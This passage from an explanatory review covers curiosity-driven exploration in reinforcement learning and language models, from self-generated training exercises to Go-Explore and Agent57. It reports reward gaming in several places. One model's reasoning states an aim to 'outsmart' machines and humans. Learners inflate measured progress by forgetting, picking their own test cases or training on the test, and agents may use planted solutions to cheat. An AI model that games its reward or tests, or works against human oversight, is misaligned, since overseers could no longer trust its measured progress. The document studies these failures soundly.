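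| Mastermind | Close to the best possible | Comparable to surprisal |
| Noisy Mastermind | Worse than random | High |
| Alchemy | Good | Summed reward good, description-length slightly behind |
| Noisy Alchemy | Worse than random | Summed reward best |

These results fit the theory well. In the noisy games, however, the frozen model provided both the rewards and the measure used to evaluate the results, because an exact calculation was feasible only without noise. The experiments also don't show how much the unwanted bonus matters when the learner has to move around its environment.

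### What the drive inherits

Barto explains that evolution can build into a reward only what stays the same from one generation to the next. If food is always in boxes, opening boxes can become rewarding in itself, but each animal still has to learn where the boxes are. Barto adds that the inside of an animal changes less between generations than its surroundings do. This is a reason to expect drives that depend on the learner's own predictions to transfer better than drives that depend on particular objects, such as boxes. A reward for better predictions makes sense wherever there is something to predict.

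Meta-learned drives are efficient because of the regularities they learn, and they should fail where those regularities no longer hold. The learner that likes opening boxes would still open them if they contained something harmful. The reward that sends learners back to the first goal they find would make them miss a second, better one. In the function experiment, the noisy tiles were in the same places in every episode, so the policy could memorize their positions. If someone swapped the noisy and quiet tiles, the policy would choose the wrong ones, and the frozen model would treat their noisy readings as nearly exact.

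A frozen model can also fail within its own family of environments. It learned from random actions, but a curious policy chooses unusual ones, and the model's predictions may be least reliable for the histories that policy produces. Surprisal makes this worse by rewarding the model's mistakes. The other two rewards compare two predictions by the same model, so errors that affect both equally cancel out. The researchers suggest training the model and the policy together, but the reward would then keep changing as the policy learned from it, which might make training unstable.

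## Do curiosity and boredom work in language models?

One common way of training language models has a kind of boredom built in, because the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves. Researchers have added curiosity by rewarding models for writing exercises of suitable difficulty or for giving unusual answers. Both approaches have raised test scores, but the curiosity reward accounts for only part of the gain, and in some systems the scores later fall. There is less evidence of curiosity in models carrying out tasks, where they often ignore useful things they come across.

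### No signal from solved problems

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its weights determine how likely each possible next token is. After a model has learned from existing text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In a popular method called group relative policy optimisation, the model answers the same problem several times and learns from the differences between its answers. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, give the formula for the "advantage" of answer i:

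A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + δ)

Here r_i is the answer's reward, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model gives eight answers, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Total size of all eight |
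| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Then only a penalty for moving away from the original model affects the weights. The totals in the last column equal 16 × √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers, so the method in effect weights problems by the square root of their learnability.

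Training on nearly solved problems also wastes effort. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all eight answers right in 43% of groups, and at 99% this rises to 92%. Dynamic sampling, part of the training method DAPO (2025), drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps drawing problems until the batch is full. This makes each update more useful, but the model still has to produce all eight answers before the program can discard them.

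Dynamic sampling also treats solved and hopeless problems the same way. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 92% of groups contain no success, and the problem looks impossible. When a group does contain a success, that success gets the largest advantage in the table. As the model improves, a fixed collection has fewer useful problems left, so developers have to find new ones or get the model to write them.

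### Exercises checked by a computer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model both write and solve programming exercises. The model proposes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. To solve an exercise, the model has to work out the output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from examples of what it does. The collection of exercises started with a single program that returns its input unchanged.

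The model attempts each exercise several times as solver. Its reward as proposer is

r = 0 if all or none of the attempts succeed, and 1 − success rate otherwise

Like PowerPlay, this favours tasks that are unsolved but solvable. The reward rises as the solver's measured success rate falls, but it is zero if every attempt fails, so exercises that the solver almost always fails usually earn nothing. For a true success rate p and eight attempts, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8, which peaks when p is about 26%. With two attempts, the average reward would be p(1 − p).

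An exercise that depends on chance could work like a noisy TV, so Zhao and colleagues run each program twice and reject it if the outputs differ. A program that prints the result of a coin flip will still pass half the time. A program that scrambles its input by a fixed rule and prints a single bit will always pass, because its output is the same on both runs, even though the solver may only be able to guess the bit.

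Absolute Zero trained a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in programming. The model's average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on three programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics tests, although all its exercises were about programs. Its combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of that size, which had trained on 57,000 problems selected by people. However, the earlier model had started from a general version of the network, and from that starting point Absolute Zero reached 46.8, below the earlier model's 48.6.

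The reward for proposing good exercises contributed little. Absolute Zero raised the general model's average by 7 points, and still raised it by 5.6 when Zhao and colleagues trained the model only as a solver. Showing the proposer earlier exercises and asking it for something different contributed more, since the average fell by 3 points without this step. Variety may therefore matter more here than exact difficulty.

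When Zhao and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, its written reasoning was sometimes worrying. In one example, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight. The sentence may just be an odd way of describing the task of writing a hard puzzle, since a proposer gets more reward when the solver struggles. But the cause of such output is harder to trace because no person chose the exercises the model learned from.

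### Exercises checked by agreement

Absolute Zero needs a computer that can run its exercises. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, do without one. They start with two copies of a model: a Challenger, which writes mathematics questions, and a Solver, which answers each question ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If p̂ is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's reward is

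r = 1 − 2 × |p̂ − 1/2|

The Challenger's reward for a question is 1 when half of the Solver's answers agree and 0 when they all do. The Challenger loses some of this reward if it writes many similar questions in one batch. It then produces 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed.

The formula measures agreement, so a question that the Solver always gets wrong in the same way counts as solved. A question about the result of a coin flip would give the Challenger an average reward of 0.75. It would pass the filter 89% of the time, and the Solver would then learn an arbitrary answer.

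R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9 (the paper also gives this result as 49.1). Absolute Zero reached 46.4, and a Solver trained on an untrained Challenger's questions reached 45.0. With the 8-billion-parameter version, R-Zero raised the average from 48.6 to 53.7, while training on the untrained Challenger's questions raised it to 52.1. Most of the larger model's gain therefore didn't depend on the reward for difficulty. In a rerun reported in *Questioning the Questions* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter model improved less, from 46.2 to 49.1.

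The gains also stop. The table shows the average mathematics score after each round of training the Challenger and then the Solver.

| Parameters | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a larger model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. One likely cause is that the Challenger's questions get harder, so the Solver's most common answer is wrong more often. GPT-4o, a stronger model, judged 79% of these answers correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline, though, because the largest model kept improving through all three rounds.

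### Why self-made exercises can ruin a model

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) argues that filtering the exercises matters more than the choice of reward. The researchers trained a model to predict the output of Python programs it had written. In some runs, a program entered the training pool only if it ran without an error and gave the same output twice. They also varied the reward for predictions, basing it either on the correct output or on how many of the model's 16 answers agreed.

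The model's accuracy started at about 14%. Under every combination of rewards tested, it rose to between 67% and 71% with the filter and fell below 1% without it.

The reward for agreement failed because sixteen identical answers earn the full reward whether they are right or wrong. All the advantages are then zero, so the model stops learning, just as it would on a solved problem. The reward for correct answers failed because the pool filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run.

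Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a toy programming language whose programs always give one definite number. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%. Solvers rewarded for agreement fell to 38% or 18%, depending on how the proposer's reward was calculated.

Letting even a few faulty programs through the filter does damage before test scores fall. When 5% of the faulty programs got through, the gap between the agreement reward and the solver's true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test questions held up until many more got through. These experiments may understate what a better reward could do, because their proposer received the highest reward for tasks that the solver never solved. Absolute Zero gives no reward for such tasks.

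*Co-rewarding* also reports that training a model on its own judgement often collapses. Its remedies are to compare the model's answers across reworded versions of the same question, or to take the answers from a slowly updated copy of the model.

Other successors change how the system produces or scores the exercises:

- *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the Challenger for disagreement among three solvers and scored 1.34 points more than R-Zero on average. Two of the solvers were the same network with different amounts of randomness. The gain on one test of 500 problems amounts to six problems.
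- *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information. Simple questions earn the proposer less as the solver improves, which pushes it towards questions that take more steps to answer.
- *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role, and covers tasks without checkable answers as well as those with them.
- *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) asks whether the Challenger needs training at all. It takes tasks from a fixed model and revises them by a random walk that the language model guides. The results with untrained proposers in Absolute Zero and R-Zero suggest that this is a reasonable question.

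### A bonus for unusual answers

A curiosity reward can also apply to the solver's answers. Dai and colleagues developed Curiosity-Driven Exploration to stop models from settling too early on one way of reasoning. They first tried counting how often a model had given similar answers, but their sorting method put most answers into the same few groups. Their next idea was a bonus for answers that the model itself finds unlikely:

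B = −(1/T) × Σ log π(o_t | question and earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and π is the probability that the model gave to token o_t. B is therefore the average surprise per token, and its exponential is known as the perplexity. The total reward for an answer is

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

where α scales the bonus and κ limits it to a fraction of the ordinary reward r. The weight ω falls during training.

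Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1 before the bonus, with ω and α set to 1 and κ to 2. A correct answer then earns 1.1 if B is 0.1 and 1.4 if B is 0.4. A wrong answer earns −0.9 and −0.6 for the same values of B. The bonus therefore favours unusual correct answers, and confident mistakes get the lowest reward.

The bonus also makes the model learn from solved problems again, but it learns only to answer them in less usual ways. If all eight answers are correct, and seven earn 1.1 while an unusual one earns 1.4, the unusual answer has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had been the only correct answer in the group.

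A second bonus applies to training methods that also estimate the reward a partly written answer will get. Dai and colleagues gave this estimator several outputs, trained each on a different part of the data, and used the standard deviation of their estimates as the bonus. The model is therefore rewarded for lines of reasoning on which the estimates disagree. They presumably disagree because the training data contain few similar lines of reasoning. Disagreement fell during training and was higher on unfamiliar question sets, which supports this explanation.

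Both bonuses were tested on a 4-billion-parameter model using four mathematics tests. The bonus for surprise raised the average score from 48.2 to 50.6. The bonus for disagreement raised the average score from 46.5 to 48.6 with 16 outputs, but only to 46.6 with two. On each of the two hardest tests, the bonus for surprise added about 2.5 points, which is less than one extra problem solved per attempt at a 30-problem test.

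Timing was crucial, since a constant ω left the average at 48.2, the same as without the bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus high early on and then switched it off. The designer of this system therefore decides when curiosity ends, whether or not the model has anything left to learn.

### Do agents investigate or only sample?

A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training. Developers also use these models as agents, which carry out longer tasks by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. In November 2026, Amayuelas and colleagues argued that current agents explore by sampling and are not curious. An agent can make its choices more random, try many answers, search through a tree of possibilities or look up documents. They argued that these methods change the model's input or how the agent picks from its output, but not the function that turns input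 into predictions.

They illustrate the difference with an agent that studies a new material. A sampling agent thinks up various hypotheses and tests them in any order. A curious agent predicts what each experiment would show under each of its competing hypotheses, then runs the experiment from which it should learn the most.

They propose five commitments that a curious agent should satisfy, and behavioural tests for four of them.

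| Commitment | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Predict how the environment will respond to actions | Ask for a prediction before an action and compare it with the result |
| Improve these predictions during the task, because of what the agent observes | Prediction error on new cases falls more than for an agent that didn't get the observations |
| Choose actions by how much they should improve the predictions | Among actions equally useful for the task, the agent prefers the more informative one, and the preference disappears when researchers remove the curiosity signal |
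| Keep the improvement after the original observations have left the model's input | Accuracy survives when researchers clear the input, but not when they clear the agent's stored memory as well |
| Choose what to investigate without being given a target | None |

The fifth condition applies only to open-ended curiosity. An agent that investigates a subject someone else chose can still be curious if it meets the other four.

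Several well-known methods fail by this standard. Curiosity-Driven Exploration rewards a model for surprise at its own answers, which gives no information about how an environment responds. Agents with a growing library of past experience may act better, but they don't choose actions to improve their predictions. Systems for scientific discovery such as AlphaEvolve come up with their own intermediate steps, but people define the overall problem.

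Amayuelas and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that language models already learn from their input, and their predictions get more accurate as observations accumulate. They accept that this in-context learning can satisfy the first two commitments. But it doesn't make an agent choose actions in order to learn from them, and the improvement is lost once the input is gone. They see the policies from the previous section, which learned to investigate with a frozen sequence model, as a step towards the third commitment.

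The reply is weaker on memory. An agent that writes its conclusions to a file and reads them the next day could pass the test for the fourth commitment, and Amayuelas and colleagues agree that a memory-based system could in principle satisfy the commitments. So the disagreement is mostly about whether agents choose actions in order to learn.

Curiosity requires interaction with an environment, but interaction doesn't guarantee curiosity. Agents with tools already interact with their environment, yet they can run a command and read the result without improving any prediction.

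The last objection is that reinforcement learning does change a model's weights. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that this usually happens before the agent starts work, so what it observes during a task can't improve the predictions it uses to choose its next action. Methods that update weights during a task, or that train a model to learn quickly from its input, would partly remove this limitation.

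Their conclusion that present agents are not curious goes further than their own criteria allow. They say that if a prediction mechanism might be hidden inside the network, the right verdict is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. They propose their tests as a starting point and don't report applying them to any agent. It is still an open question whether a strong agent would pick the more informative of two equally useful commands, and it would be fairly easy to test.

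### Three systems that come closer

Amayuelas and colleagues say that three existing systems choose their actions based on what they expect to learn. WorldLLM keeps a set of hypotheses, written in ordinary language, about how its environment responds. A language model revises them after new observations, and the system explores without outside reward. The model's weights never change, but Amayuelas and colleagues say WorldLLM meets the first four commitments.

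WorldLLM compared several curiosity rewards, and raw prediction error worked best. Learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate, as it often is for smaller learners. Raw prediction error could still trap the system in a more random environment.

SENSEI trains a world model and rewards its policy for going where epistemic uncertainty is high. It stores what it learns in its weights. It also uses a measure of interestingness that is fixed before exploration begins.

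AutoDiscovery looks for findings in datasets. It prompts a language model to rate its belief in a hypothesis, runs an experiment on the data, and then prompts the model for a new rating. The reward is the size of the change in belief, known as Bayesian surprise. On the usual definition, a rise from 50% to 90% gives a reward of 0.53 bits. A search procedure then concentrates on lines of inquiry that have produced large changes. The system chooses its own questions, so it comes closest to the fifth commitment, but people supply the datasets. The reward also depends on how well the model's ratings reflect what is already known. If the model gives a well-known fact a rating near 50%, the system can earn a reward for confirming it.

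### Agents that overlook the answer

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use what they find. They planted a complete solution in each agent's environment, either as a file called "solution.sh" in its working folder or as a command listed in the help text. They recorded how often the agent saw the solution and how often it opened or ran it. The table shows the results for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, averaged over ten attempts per task.

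| Tasks | Saw the solution | Used it | Success with nothing planted | Success with the solution planted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| Everyday tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld) | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

In AppWorld, the help text stated that the command returned the complete solution. In one version of the software tasks, the file was named "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md", and the agent used the file in 7% of runs.

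To check whether the agents had suspected a trap, Engländer and colleagues had another language model read the agents' reasoning in the runs where they saw the solution and didn't use it. It found no case of suspicion. In the software tasks, the reasoning didn't mention the solution at all in more than 96% of these runs. The agents were able to use it, however. When the researchers told gpt-oss-120b to run the file in the command-line tasks, it did so 95% of the time. Reminding it to think about whether anything it had seen was relevant raised use from 37% to 53%.

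More reasoning also raised use of the planted solution, from 11% at the lowest setting to 37% at the highest. An extra tool for editing files made agents better at fixing software but less likely to use the planted solution. Telling agents to look into every file they found raised use from 23% to 37%. It also raised success on the original command-line tasks, where nothing was planted, from 40.0% to 44.5%.

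The paper slightly overstates its result when it concludes that, in most runs, even the best-configured agents ignore the solutions they find. In the command-line tasks, GLM-4.7 used the solution in about 63% of the runs where it saw one. The models tested were also open models from 2025. More reasoning helped, so stronger models may do better.

It is also unclear how much the test reveals about curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents don't improve their predictions from what they observe, but Engländer and colleagues measured whether agents opened a file, not what they predicted. An agent might leave the file alone because training has taught it to do tasks itself, a habit that may not appear in its written reasoning. Another agent might open the file because it is willing to cheat.

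Training can make agents less likely to explore their environment. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks, then tested both in AppWorld after planting solutions there. The model trained on AppWorld succeeded more often on a single attempt (44% compared with 35%). With ten attempts per task, the broadly trained model solved slightly more tasks and was more likely to use the planted solution at least once (42% compared with 27%).

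The researchers suggest that training examples rarely contain surprises, so models learn to look only for what they expect. They tried three kinds of fine-tuning to correct this, including training on examples in which files disappeared and came back halfway through a task. None made agents use the solutions more often.

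## How does a curious learner waste its time even without noise?

A curious learner can waste its time even in a completely predictable environment. It may earn reward by relearning what it has forgotten, lose track of places it has only half explored, study useless details, or neglect its task because exploring earns more reward. Researchers have at least partial fixes for each of these failures, though most have drawbacks.

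### Earning reward by forgetting

If nothing penalises forgetting, a learner can keep earning reward by forgetting a room and relearning it. Suppose its world model has an average error of 5 bits on a fixed set of questions about the room. Studying the room lowers the error to 3 bits, and training elsewhere raises it to 5 again. The table compares a reward that counts only decreases in error with a signed reward, which also subtracts increases.

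| Event | Error afterwards | Gains only | Signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learns | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Forgets | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| Relearns | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Forgets | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | | 4 | 0 |

After 1,000 cycles of learning and forgetting, the model is no better than at the start, but the first reward totals 2,000 bits while the second totals zero. Chartouny and colleagues proposed rewarding the absolute value of progress to draw learners back to changed rooms. That reward would be even worse here, because it also adds 2 bits for each loss.

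Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove that a learner cannot cheat in this way if its signed reward is measured on a "sealed audit", a fixed test that it cannot choose, alter or train on. As in Bhaskara and Wang's derivation, successive falls in error add up to the total fall, so the total signed reward equals the total improvement, whatever happened in between. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it.

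A real test has a finite number of cases. Δ is the largest gap between a model's error on the test and its error on all possible cases, across every model the learner could become. However long training lasts, the total reward can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, one Δ for the first model and one for the last. With 1,000 possible models, 512 test cases and errors between 0 and 4.6, the standard formula for Δ gives a 2Δ of 0.94 at 95% confidence. For a large network that could memorise the whole test, the bound is too loose to be informative. Mittal and Gupta checked the core of the theory in the proof-checking language Lean, but did not check the formula for Δ.

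They then broke the conditions one at a time, mostly using programs that generate coloured-grid puzzles with hidden rules.

| Broken condition | Reward | True improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only gains count | 1.42 | −0.07 |
| The learner chooses the cases that measure its progress | 29 to 30 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| The learner trains on the test, which has 24 cases | 2.39 | −1.50 |

A learner can inflate its apparent progress even if it sees only its test score. With 8,000 queries to a test of 200 cases, an attacking program raised its apparent progress 3.24 above its true progress, about twice the calculated limit of 1.64. The gap stayed below the limit when the researchers rounded the scores, released a score only once, or drew a fresh sample of cases for each query. The attack also failed against tests of 3,200 cases or more.

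The signed reward did less to speed up learning. Mittal and Gupta used it to choose which of 32 puzzle families, eight of them random, a model should practise. The model filled in 38.7% of the relevant cells correctly, compared with 37.6% when it practised all families equally and 39.1% when it practised only the learnable ones.

The method also needs someone to write the test in advance. The learner gets no reward for discovering anything the test doesn't cover, and in an unknown environment that could be most of what there is to find. Schmidhuber instead proposes measuring progress on the learner's whole history. This needs no outside test, but the learner's choices determine what goes into that history.

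### Losing the way back

Forgetting can also cut a learner off from places it has not finished exploring. Suppose it starts between two corridors, each 100 cells long, and gets a reward for every cell it hasn't seen before. It explores 40 cells of the left corridor, wanders into the right one by chance, and follows the rewards there to the end. The left corridor still has 60 unseen cells, but the 40 cells leading to them no longer give any reward. If the learner has forgotten the way, it has to reach the unseen cells by luck. Moving at random from the start, it would need about 9,900 steps on average to reach the first one.

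*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem detachment. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) attributes it to a distant intrinsic reward combined with forgetting.

A learner that remembers the way back to a place may still fail to reach it, because most algorithms mix random actions into everything the learner does. Ecoffet and colleagues call this derailment. If the way back takes 50 exact moves, and each has a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one that ruins the attempt, the learner arrives only 7.7% of the time. Lowering the chance of a random move to 1% raises the success rate to 61%, but the learner then hardly explores once it arrives.

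The Go-Explore method separates returning to known situations from exploring new ones. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, with the best sequence of actions found so far for reaching each one. It repeatedly picks a promising situation from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores with random actions, adding any new situations to the archive. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, compares this to lighting up a house one room after another.

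In a simulator, the learner can easily return to an earlier state because the program can restore a saved one. The action sequences the learner finds this way are fragile, so a second phase uses them as demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with small disturbances.

In 2020 these policies averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The best earlier method under the same rules had scored 11,618. On *Pitfall!*, they averaged 6,954 points, slightly above the human average, while earlier methods had scored nothing under those rules.

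Ecoffet and colleagues compared Go-Explore with a curiosity reward on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and got an extrinsic reward only when it succeeded. Go-Explore found successful sequences for all four shelves. A learner rewarded for reaching rarely visited situations never succeeded, although it trained for 50 times as long and used the same description of the scene. It got intrinsic reward for touching the object but did not learn to grasp it reliably. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this failure to derailment.

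A robot in the real world cannot restore a saved state, so they also trained a policy to walk back to entries in the archive. With hand-picked features such as the room number and the player's position, this policy averaged 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, while restoring saved states led to an average of 1.73 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. In *First Go, then Post-Explore*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of exploring after arrival by switching it on and off within the same algorithm. Exploring after arrival helped learners reach more varied situations in both mazes and simulated robot tasks.

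Go-Explore still needs a rule for which situations count as different. The archive becomes too large to use if every screen gets its own entry, but no screen after the first counts as new if they all share one. The hand-picked features improved the scores so much because they left out everything that didn't matter for exploring.

### Learning things that are no use

A room with 20 light switches has 1,048,576 possible patterns of lights. A learner rewarded for improving its predictions finds out what each switch does in about 20 presses, and then gets no more reward from the room. If it is rewarded for seeing something new instead, it can keep collecting reward for a million patterns, even though they are all predictable once it knows what the switches do.

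Rewarding progress doesn't always help, because useless facts can be learnable too. A telephone directory with 100,000 random seven-digit numbers contains about 2.3 million bits, while the four-digit code to a safe full of treasure contains 13.3. If progress means a fall in surprise, a learner earns far more reward for memorizing the directory than for learning the code. Blad and colleagues note more generally that some of what a model learns may never help with its task.

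Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, suspect a problem of this kind in *Pitfall!*, where a timer keeps changing the screen even if the player stays in one room. They also built a maze whose walls changed colour at every step. A learner using Random Network Distillation avoided the walls, because touching one ended the episode, but it didn't explore the maze, since moving back and forth between two positions already showed it new colours. The colours were random, but a long fixed sequence would look just as new. When the learner instead used features trained to reveal its last action, which leave out the colours, it explored each branch of the maze in turn. Such features would still include the light switches, because the learner controls them.

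Designers can miss such problems if they develop a method on one game. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues tested this in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), using bonuses, the usual name for intrinsic rewards added to the game score. They ran the same strong learning algorithm with each of four bonuses, including Random Network Distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and tuned each on *Montezuma's Revenge*. For comparison, they also ran the algorithm without a bonus, having it take its best known action most of the time and a random one otherwise.

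On *Montezuma's Revenge*, three of the four bonuses raised the score to around 5,000, far above the comparison. On the six other games with rare rewards, the bonuses made no visible difference, and on *Gravitar* the comparison did better. Across 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and did about as much harm in others.

Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether poor tuning or too little training explained the failure. Tuning two of the bonuses on five easier games didn't change the overall result. Neither did training for a billion frames instead of 200 million, although Random Network Distillation continued to improve on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers suggest that the stronger algorithm already provides some of the benefit of a bonus because it replays rare, important experiences more often. Success on *Montezuma's Revenge* was a poor guide to success on other games, but the study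 doesn't show how much of the failure came from irrelevant novelty.

### When exploring pays better than the task

A learner can also explore thoroughly and still do badly at its task. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a room of 15 by 15 cells, empty except for one coin. Taking the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 200 steps. Suppose each new cell adds η to the reward. The coin is 10 steps away on average, so walking straight to it earns about 1 + 10η. Wandering for the whole episode without taking the coin earns up to 200η, which is more if η is above 1/190, or about 0.005. A learner that counted its steps could do even better by taking the coin on the last step, but would still take 20 times as long as necessary.

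If the coin didn't end the episode, the learner could take it first and then explore. The conflict disappears when both rewards require the same behaviour. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves this for a task in which a learner reproduces a dictated sequence. Getting more symbols right increases the task reward and never reduces the bonus, so under mild conditions the best policies stay the same however large η is.

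A bonus that fades should eventually stop competing with the task, but it then gives the learner no reason to return to a half-explored place. The Never Give Up system therefore has a bonus that comes back in every episode:

r_int = (novelty within this episode) × (lifelong novelty, limited to between 1 and 5)

The first factor compares the current situation with a memory that the program empties at the start of each episode. The second uses Random Network Distillation and falls to 1 as a place becomes familiar. A familiar place is therefore always worth visiting once per episode, so the learner can cross it to reach new ones.

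To stop this permanent bonus from spoiling the task, the system trains 32 policies in one network, each with a different η. One has η = 0, so it is trained only to raise the score. On *Pitfall!* that policy averaged 8,400 points, and a version of the system with a single curious policy did at least as well. But on *Pong*, where scores run from −21 to 21, the single curious policy scored −9.4, while the full system's score-only policy scored 19.6. Sharing a network still lowered the score on *Beam Rider*, where the full system got 68,700 and the same learning method without curiosity got 111,100.

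Agent57 made two main changes to Never Give Up. It used separate networks to estimate future score and future bonus, which raised performance on *Surround* from random play to nearly perfect. It also used a bandit algorithm to choose among the 32 policies at the start of each episode, based on their recent game scores. On some games it began with curious policies and later switched to ones that focused on the score.

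In 2020 Agent57 became the first learning system to beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a common benchmark. It needed 78 billion frames on *Skiing*, or about 41 years of continuous play. Ecoffet and colleagues add that the games were mostly deterministic, which made them easier than the usual standard. The result left little to prove about human-level Atari scores, and several later papers focused on controlling how a bonus affects the task.

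Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, start from the observation that Random Network Distillation helps on *Montezuma's Revenge* but hurts on *James Bond*. They require the curious policy to score as well as the best policy trained only for the score. Nobody knows that best score in advance, so their method trains a score-only policy alongside the curious one. The curious policy maximises the total of

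(1 + α) × r_ext + r_int

and the method adjusts α according to the difference between the two policies' scores. If the curious policy scores 60, the other scores 100 and the step size is 0.01, α rises by 0.4. If the curious policy does better, α falls and curiosity counts for more. The method matched the better of the two approaches on both games.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes the reverse arrangement, in which the learner maximises extrinsic reward while collecting at least a fixed amount of intrinsic reward. This guarantees some exploration but not the best score.

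### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Chen and colleagues' method does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. An older approach does. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed that a designer can safely add an extra reward of the form

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each situation, s is the situation before the action and s′ the one after. With γ = 1, moving from a potential of 3 to one of 5 earns 2, and moving back costs 2, so going round in circles earns nothing. If every episode ends at a potential of zero, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s_0) for every policy, where s_0 is the starting situation. The ranking of policies then stays the same.

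Signed progress has the same form, with the negative of the error as the potential. But the potential's final value isn't fixed, so signed progress still favours policies that leave the learner with a better model.

The 1999 result did not cover rewards that depend on the learner's history, as most curiosity rewards do. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to these rewards. In one version, the learner receives its bonuses as usual, then loses them all on the last step of the episode. With γ = 1, bonuses of 3, 2 and 1 lead to a final penalty of 6. In two simple environments, the method kept learners from settling on a poor policy and could speed up training.

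The method did not carry over to harder games. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge* along with two related methods, one that takes each bonus back after a fixed delay and one that gradually reduces all bonuses to zero. None of them outperformed Random Network Distillation alone. Discounting may be part of the reason. With γ = 0.99, a penalty must be about 23,000 times as large as a bonus received 1,000 steps earlier to cancel it.

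A more basic difficulty is that these proofs concern the policy that is best once learning is over, while a bonus is meant to help a learner that has not yet found that policy. If the learner already expects to lose every bonus later, the bonuses give it little reason to explore.

Forbes and colleagues therefore propose changing a bonus only where it would alter which action is best. Suppose going left is worth 10 in future score and 1 in future bonus, while going right is worth 8 and 4. The sums are 11 and 12, so the bonus would make the learner go the wrong way. Their method cuts the bonus for going right to just under 3 and leaves the bonus for going left unchanged. Unlike the earlier methods, it lets the total bonus depend on what the learner does, and it outperformed plain Random Network Distillation on *Montezuma's Revenge*. In practice, it must rely on the learner's own estimates of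 future score and bonus. When rewards are rare, the score estimates are least reliable before the learner has found any points, which is also when it most needs to explore.

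## When is curious exploration dangerous, and what can limit it?

A curious learner playing Mario loses only time when it falls into a pit, because it can start again, but a robot that drives off a roof may not be able to. Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, assumed that building a world model is worthwhile and chose not to worry that "curiosity may kill the cat". His learner could still receive negative rewards, such as pain for bumping into a wall, but it could learn only from penalties it survived.

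### A proof that trying everything is fatal

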